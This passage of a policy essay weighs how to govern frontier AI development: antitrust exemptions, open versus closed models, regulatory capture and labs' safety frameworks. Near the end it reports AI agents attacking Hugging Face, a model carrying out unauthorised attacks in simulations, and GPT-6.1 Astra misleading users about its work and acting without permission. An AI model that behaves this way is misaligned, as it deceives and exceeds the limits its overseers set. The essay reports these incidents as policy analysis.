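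An AI law is possible. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Until Congress acts, the companies could agree on limits among themselves, but this may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like one to restrict output or innovation, and that exceptions for joint research give only partial protection.

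Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust exemption in September. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Gold (2026) reported that same month on an attempt to put one into law, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and suggests how to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Competition officials are also sceptical, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said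 that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The department's current antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern.

The companies respond that they want to do more than share safety information. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination most useful for pacing AI development is "legally challenging" and needs government support. He also argued that laws take time while AI advances quickly, and that evaluators inside each company would make voluntary agreements easier to verify.

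Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. Competition agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover dangerous behaviour in AI models. But that guidance covered threats and defences, not prices, output or strategic plans. A joint limit on how fast companies develop products is much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent.

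Under a Justice Department procedure, a company can describe a planned arrangement and ask whether the department would challenge it. The developers could submit a specific pacing agreement, including its time limits and rules on who may join. If the department approved it, they would not need an exemption, and if it refused, they would have much better evidence that they need one.

Under an antitrust exemption, each company would still gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. A law that set the same waiting period for everyone would penalize cheating, and companies that obeyed it would not be colluding. So the exemption is at best a stopgap, and a poor substitute for a law if companies use it to delay one.

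### Leicht's middle course

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI policy, expects the state to take control of AI whatever the companies propose. He argues in *Locked Down* that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, such as tanks and missiles, and that AI is easier to absorb than most because it needs huge data centres and the companies need the government's goodwill. The government also needs the companies, for its strategic lead and the stock market. Advanced AI could then help monitor everyone else's chips and software, so control might last.

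Leicht would accept state control of AI but divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. He rejects both resisting state control altogether and simply trusting the security agencies. According to ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he thinks a pause in development would not work but a coordinated slowdown might.

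This is more realistic than a plan that relies on one good regulator, and it answers Le Pogam's complaint better than Amodei does. Some of the divisions would help more than others. Intelligence and civilian agencies both answer to the president, so splitting power between them would slow a reckless president but not stop one. Congress, the courts and outside evaluators would be harder for a president to control. More overseers also means more people with access to secret models, which weakens the protection against theft that a small group offers. Still, a dozen well-chosen people in Congress and the evaluation groups would add far less risk than a fourth or fifth company with thousands of staff.

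### What would show whether one project or several is safer

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small test of whether separate companies can restrain one another. If Google and OpenAI have also postponed training or lengthened their safety tests by January, the case for merging the companies gets weaker. If they use the six weeks to catch up, voluntary restraint has failed and something has to compel them. One delay can't show whether restraint works, because companies postpone projects for many reasons, but several delays and the responses to them would start to show a pattern.

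A single project needs a different test. In the race model, a team with no close rival uses its lead to work on safety, but a national project might use it to get further ahead of China. A pilot like Belfield's could show which is more likely before anyone closed the existing companies. The most useful evidence would be a case in which the board refused a training run that the project's leaders wanted and was not overruled. Outside specialists could also try to steal a model from the pilot and from the companies, to test whether one guarded site is safer than several.

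Either arrangement needs a way to tell how fast AI is advancing. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering questions, so countries that agreed to limit the pace of AI development would have no equivalent of the satellites that counted missiles.

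Evaluators inside a company can see much more than a satellite can. If they can measure how much AI is speeding up research, a regulator could enforce the same limit on five companies, leaving little reason to accept the dangers of a single project. Otherwise, reducing the number of developers is one of the few ways left to slow the race. To test the measurements, two teams of evaluators could study the same company separately and compare their estimates. If one team found that AI had doubled the speed of research and the other found a tenfold increase, a legal speed limit would not yet be reliably enforceable.

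## The case for open and competitive development

People who favour open and competitive development think the main benefit of having more developers is that outsiders find mistakes a company's own staff miss. They think the race model leaves this out, since it includes only the pressure developers put on one another to cut corners. They also think no company or government should decide alone who may work on the technology, even for the sake of safety.

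### Safety as error correction

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wrote the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and finds the wish to restrict access reasonable. But he objects that restriction lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. "Safety is error correction", he writes, arguing that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

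If one team of testers has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that ten independent teams all miss it is less than 3%. But ten teams running the same standard tests would do little better than one, so the gain from adding teams depends on outsiders who think differently from the company's staff.

Aviation is a good example of error correction, but it fits the case for open models poorly. Investigators examine crashes and publish what they find, and regulators certify a design before it carries passengers, though manufacturers never had to give their designs away. The example supports giving inspectors access, which a closed developer could do.

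A company that grants access can also limit it. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade some of its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers complained, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. Such a policy also makes testing less reliable, because results could depend on who the company thought was asking.

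Downloaded weights avoid that problem. Researchers can run the same version as often as they like, study its internal workings, and retrain it to remove a fault without asking anyone. But they can't read it the way programmers read open-source software, because they may have all of its parameters and still not know why it misbehaves.

Open models could also make a seizure of power harder. If courts, universities and foreign governments ran good models on their own machines, a president or chief executive could not cut off their access. This protection depends on how good the open models are, so it would be weakest in the period of very fast progress that worries Cotra.

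### A research commons

Konwinski wants researchers from universities and companies to build a "research commons" with access to the best models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares the choice between open and closed development to the one made for the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on.

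The internet is a mixed precedent for open AI development. Its protocols are still open, but a few companies now dominate the search and cloud computing services built on them. Advanced AI also poses a risk that internet protocols don't, because someone might use it to design a weapon.

Funding is the harder problem. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards new designs, alignment techniques and tests that the companies overlook. That is plausible, and it would make the commons a good critic of the leading developers, but it would not by itself end their lead. The commons would also need a rule for what to do if its own researchers built something dangerous. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs", so somebody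 would have to decide what to withhold, though unlike a company, that person would not be selling a rival product.

### Who signed the open-weights letter

The industry made its version of the argument in an open letter on 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked Washington to avoid early restrictions on open models, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and invest in shared datasets. The letter came four days after news broke that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

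On safety, they argued that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability.

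Twenty-five companies and organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had done so by 3 August. The most obvious commercial interests were these:

| Companies | Signed? | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Yes | Sales of hardware to customers who run their own models |
| Box, ServiceNow, Perplexity, DoorDash | Yes | Cheaper models and less dependence on a few suppliers |
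| Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI | Yes | Freedom to keep publishing models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Yes | Cheap foundations for the start-ups they fund |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Cloud customers, whichever models win |
| OpenAI, Google | Yes, after the launch | Goodwill, and cover for their own smaller open models |
| Anthropic | No | Less competition if Washington restricted open models |

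Nvidia has a stronger interest in open models than it may appear. Tom's Hardware points out that companies running these models on their own machines have no in-house chips to use instead, unlike Google and Amazon. At the launch, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned Washington about strong Chinese open models, Fortune (2026) reported. Yet OpenAI and Google later signed a letter that also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Signing went somewhat against their own interests, since closed developers are the ones whose models others copy.

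Nearly every signatory had something to gain, and so did the company that refused to sign. The letter's arguments therefore have to be judged on their merits, not by the number of signatures.

### The charge that safety is a moat

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, has spent more than a year accusing Anthropic of trying to keep competitors out. In October 2025 he attacked Jack Clark, one of its founders, for a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. In August 2026 he called the idea of testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest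 Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

Sacks sharpened the charge in his 13 September reply to Amodei's request for a coordinated slowdown, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. Refusing to do so until they got their preferred rules, he argued, would show what they really wanted.

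Two days later Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, made a similar complaint at Georgetown University. Companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", he said, in remarks quoted by The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and named no company. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, agreed with the criticism, though he too has a commercial interest.

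Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* reports that Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. If so, legal barriers to entry would matter more, because the cost barrier is shrinking. But the cost is falling only for companies trying to catch up. Taking the lead is still getting more expensive, and regulation adds little to a cost that already runs to billions.

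### What particular rules would cost

Whether a safety rule protects large companies from smaller competitors depends on the rule. Audits are the strongest example for Sacks's argument, because their cost barely depends on a company's size. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts them with product liability, whose cost grows with the harm a product does. If outside evaluation cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.1% to the costs of a developer that spends $20 billion a year and 10% to those of one that spends $200 million.

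The worst form of capture is a law that requires only what the leading companies already do. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal monitoring, verification teams, outside auditors and board oversight. The newsletter AI Central notes that every frontier lab already had these arrangements, and that the accord suggests eventually making them law. If that happened, smaller firms would have to build them from scratch.

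A size threshold can prevent this by exempting small developers, but only if it rises as computing power grows. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that lack the means to comply. If every developer's computing power keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power will reach their present level in about two years. A threshold defined relative to the leaders' computing power would avoid this.

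Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up if it covered only the most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* makes the same point about Anthropic and a slower pace in general. A company that wanted only to shield itself from competitors would be foolish to ask for that version. A wait that covered every developer equally would roughly preserve the existing order.

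Rules about misuse could do the most damage to open developers. A closed developer can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Ball, who sees real benefits in open models, notes that this is often impossible once users run a model themselves, and that users can often remove its safeguards cheaply. A law requiring every frontier developer to monitor and block requests would amount to a ban on open frontier models. So might the liability that Sacks prefers to regulation, if courts held developers responsible for what strangers did with modified copies. In both cases, the burden and the danger arise because developers have little control over models that users run themselves, so a heavy burden on open models doesn't prove that closed companies wrote the rule to hurt them.

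### Who would capture the regulator

Ball wrote that paper before he joined OpenAI. He argues that any single government regulator of AI would be open to capture, even without corruption. The regulator would know less than the firms, and its staff would talk to them constantly and find it hard not to defer to them.

However, he was more worried about other professions and industries. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, which are all powerful in American politics. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that protect their jobs, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. He thought legislatures should settle these disputes in the open. He also wrote that technology companies had seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. That claim is less convincing now than the rest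 of his argument, because the heads of the leading developers are asking for federal oversight.

Ball proposes competition among regulators instead. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. If one body failed, developers and officials could turn to another. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they rely on the government to supervise the private bodies, and companies could lobby the government too.

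### Releases that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to openness is that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. This concern became part of a congressional investigation in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, spent seven months studying American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their report's foreword describes a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, that could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. An American developer had judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months before. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

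The American developer had an interest in saying so, but the US government's standards agency also found that the model was the most capable open-weight release so far at cyberattacks. The chairs add that in the autumn an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks.

The letter's reply that defenders need equally good models is reasonable for software, because five months is enough time to find and fix many flaws if defenders have the stronger model during that time. The reply is much weaker for biological weapons, because people cannot be protected as quickly as software can be patched. A sensible policy might therefore allow most open releases but hold back models that are dangerous in areas where defence is slow. Ball took a similar position in 2025, judging that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks but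 that this could change.

### Reliance on Chinese models

Open models also come from a few large companies, which weakens the claim that openness spreads control. Closed developers can charge for every query, while open ones find it harder to earn revenue, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026). In July there were few American open developers, and one of the most closely watched, Reflection AI, was worth $25 billion but had yet to release a model. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). American models could cost up to 30 times as much.

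The House chairs see this reliance as a security risk. They compare it with the telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Models may be harder to remove, because developers adapt and rename them. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX now owns, built its own model from one of Moonshot's and told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). The chairs also point to stricter licences and to reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to China's best models.

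The comparison with Huawei is only partly right, because a customer can run a downloaded model on its own computers, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing can take it back. This protects people who rely on a harmless model, though it also means a dangerous one can't be recalled. Users still depend on the developer for the next version, which they would need within months to keep up. Uren finds the chairs "a bit handwavy" about specific risks, since any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss.

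One fault could still spread to hundreds of products if they are all built on the same open Chinese model. Each owner could fix its own copy, but no one could fix them all, whereas a closed developer can fix its model for every customer at once.

The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. In a letter the House Homeland Security Committee published in July, they had accepted that companies choose Chinese models partly to avoid depending on a few closed suppliers. Their report is therefore an argument against relying on China and, in part, for something like Konwinski's commons.

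### When a warning is both sincere and profitable

Goble (2026) writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist". A locksmith who warns about burglars, for example, may be both right and sincere, and still sell more locks as a result. Albergotti, who edits technology coverage at Semafor, judged that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". That is a journalist's impression, but Amodei's record gives it some support. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that accuses him of building a cartel, recounts that he asked a Senate committee for a testing and auditing regime in 2023. Anthropic was then a young company, and its larger rivals would have found the costs easier to bear.

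Sacks judges the companies' sincerity by whether they slow down without waiting for Washington. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model seems to pass this test. But in the same post, Sacks wrote that trading some power for reliability was simply good business after the Hugging Face attack. If so, a slowdown can't show a company's motives, because a cynical company would slow down too.

The details of a company's lobbying would be better evidence of its motives. A company that wants safety should accept a regulatory threshold that rises as the leading models advance, public money for small developers' audits, and liability for its own products. These provisions would all weaken a leading company's advantage over its competitors without making the leading models less safe. If Anthropic lobbied to remove them from a bill, that would be good evidence for Sacks's argument. If Anthropic supported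 rules that bind only the top two or three developers, that would be good evidence against his argument, especially if the support continued after a rival caught up.

Congress can act without first settling why companies warn about their models. A sincere company could still propose a rule that ruins its competitors, and the danger could be real even if the company warning of it is cynical. Government testers can check whether a model does what its developer warns of, and small developers can estimate what a draft rule would cost them.

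## Whether safety promises hold when rivals are close

Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Most of these promises are voluntary. If companies keep them even when rivals are only weeks behind, race dynamics are less dangerous than critics think.

### How a safety framework works

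A safety framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and the company tests each new model against them. If a model crosses one, the company needs stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the model or filters that block requests for help with weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. At the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing a model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, because such a model could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

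The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- A model could stand in for the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on an AI system so heavily that it could carry out sabotage, for example in the training of its own successor, and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.
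- AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or has probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

The doubling in the last threshold is harder to reach than it sounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose. At both companies, then, the executives responsible for revenue also make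 the first decision about risk and usually the final one.

### The clause OpenAI added

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

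A company can easily keep stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none, so the last condition may not require much. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but it gets easier to meet as the number of dangerous models grows. Once criminals can use one, a second may add little risk and a third even less. Several companies could each truthfully report a negligible increase, even if five badly protected models were together much worse than one. The promise of a public announcement is the most useful part, because outsiders would at least know that a rival's release was the reason for the change.

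The same revision made previously mandatory tests for whether a model could spread disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder noted that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. These reports suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, though they don't show that it has ever used the clause.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

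Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause. But a footnote added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

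Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

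Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to taking alone. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

It still makes three commitments that depend on rivals. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research:

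1. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it has to.
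3. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

| | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's current policy |
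|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strict requirements | The company's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry |
| Clear lead over rivals | Requirements apply | Will delay until it can argue that the risk is contained |
| Close rivals, all careful | Requirements apply | Will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| Close rivals, one careless | May relax requirements, on four conditions | No duty to delay |
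| Public notice | Must announce any relaxation | Must explain how rivals' risks affected its decision, if it relied on them |

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave themselves free to go ahead in a close race with a careless rival. OpenAI's written promise is stronger because the company has to justify an exception, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it finds enough evidence about its rivals.

OpenAI also announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, and OpenAI promised tougher safeguards. The company has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under Californian and European law.

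Anthropic's commitments about rivals may already apply. In a 2 November draft of its stock market filing, Anthropic warned that it might be close to the threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that cites Gizmodo. The change came more from a reassessment of where its models are heading than from any single breakthrough. With its American rivals so close, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. To trigger the second commitment, it would need strong evidence that every close rival is careful.

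Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A company that no longer expects to keep a promise is right to announce it, and Anthropic did so openly. But it gave up the pledge before needing it. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that a careful developer pausing while others pressed ahead was a situation that "has not yet arisen". So the prospect of a close race was enough to weaken the promise.

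### How companies score against their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the 16 companies that signed, using a detailed rubric for each commitment and giving points only for what the companies had publicly disclosed.

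The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, which isn't proof of poor security, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The study shows that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. It doesn't compare companies' conduct when rivals were close and when they were not.

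In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American school scale on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is below 0.7. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so it is not neutral about how careful companies should be.

| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
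| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had an earlier grade and rose for one. The top three companies did best on sharing information, with grades from B- to B+. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

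These grades do not measure whether companies keep promises. Anthropic's grade stayed the same even though it had dropped its best-known pledge between the two gradings. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The index's most direct evidence about promises comes from its reviewers, who found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Rivalry could explain why all four moved the same way, but so could a shared realisation that nobody in 2023 had known how to write a workable pause rule.

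### Releases that companies held back

Companies have nevertheless held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from general sale and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Anthropic's written promises did not require this, because no threshold in its policy covers hacking. In June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

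Anthropic lost about two months of general sales because of the restriction. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and a comparable Chinese open-weight model took about five months to appear. Anthropic could therefore wait two months without losing its lead. The episode shows that a company will accept a delay when it is well ahead, and Anthropic's policy promises a delay in that same situation.

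OpenAI had less room to slow down, but in August it slowed work on its Astra model after early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models for that reason before. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it did not restart its largest run until 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said staff could not continue their work until they met the requirements, however long that took, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the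 extra monitoring at about 20%. That overhead is ongoing, and a rival without such monitoring could use the same computing power for research.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it rated the model Critical. Its safety framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

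Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at handling long tasks on its own. But in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools when that was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Training a model to keep going when a task gets hard can also make it more likely to overstep its limits, so OpenAI had to balance the two.

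By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up an October launch but not all the work behind the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hopes to build future models on the same base. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and followed it with two more models, Sol and Luna, so customers still had something new (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best models were nearly level on independent tests. Any gain rivals made in between was too small or too brief to show in those scores. Only the companies' sales records would show whether customers left in October.

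This is good evidence that a safety team can stop a launch while rivals are close. It is weaker evidence that a team could do so over a catastrophic risk, because this defect would have hurt OpenAI's business anyway. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June.

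In June Anthropic said it would slow down or stop only if the other leading developers verifiably did the same (Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*, in Russian). But in November it delayed its next model by six weeks on its own. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It is also setting up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

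Amodei wrote of "costly delays", a phrase quoted by Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic had released its latest models only three weeks before, so it gave up fairly little by pausing releases then. It would give up more by extending the delay in late January, when rivals may have newer models on sale. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough, so the January decision will be a better test of the company than the November one.

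### What departing staff said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because Coxon believed that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. At a protest outside Anthropic's offices in November, on the day its shares began trading, Coxon said that "the companies are the problem" and called for a ban on AI that designs its own successors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that Coxon wanted Anthropic to lobby governments for the ban and to coordinate with its rivals. On this view, companies should respond to competition by seeking a common rule rather than use it to justify continuing without one.

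Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team the same week, also described the pressure from rivals. According to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press, he wrote that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do right by the world but feel trapped, because if their company stops, less scrupulous people will take its place, and if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm. Anthropic uses the same argument in its policy.

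David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports that answer, but a company can cancel a bad model and still have a culture in which staff find it hard to raise concerns.

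Amodei's September call for a slowdown came days after Coxon's resignation and accepted part of the criticism. In the November essay, Amodei defended staying in the race, arguing that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That could work for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is harder to see how it would persuade a rival to pause.

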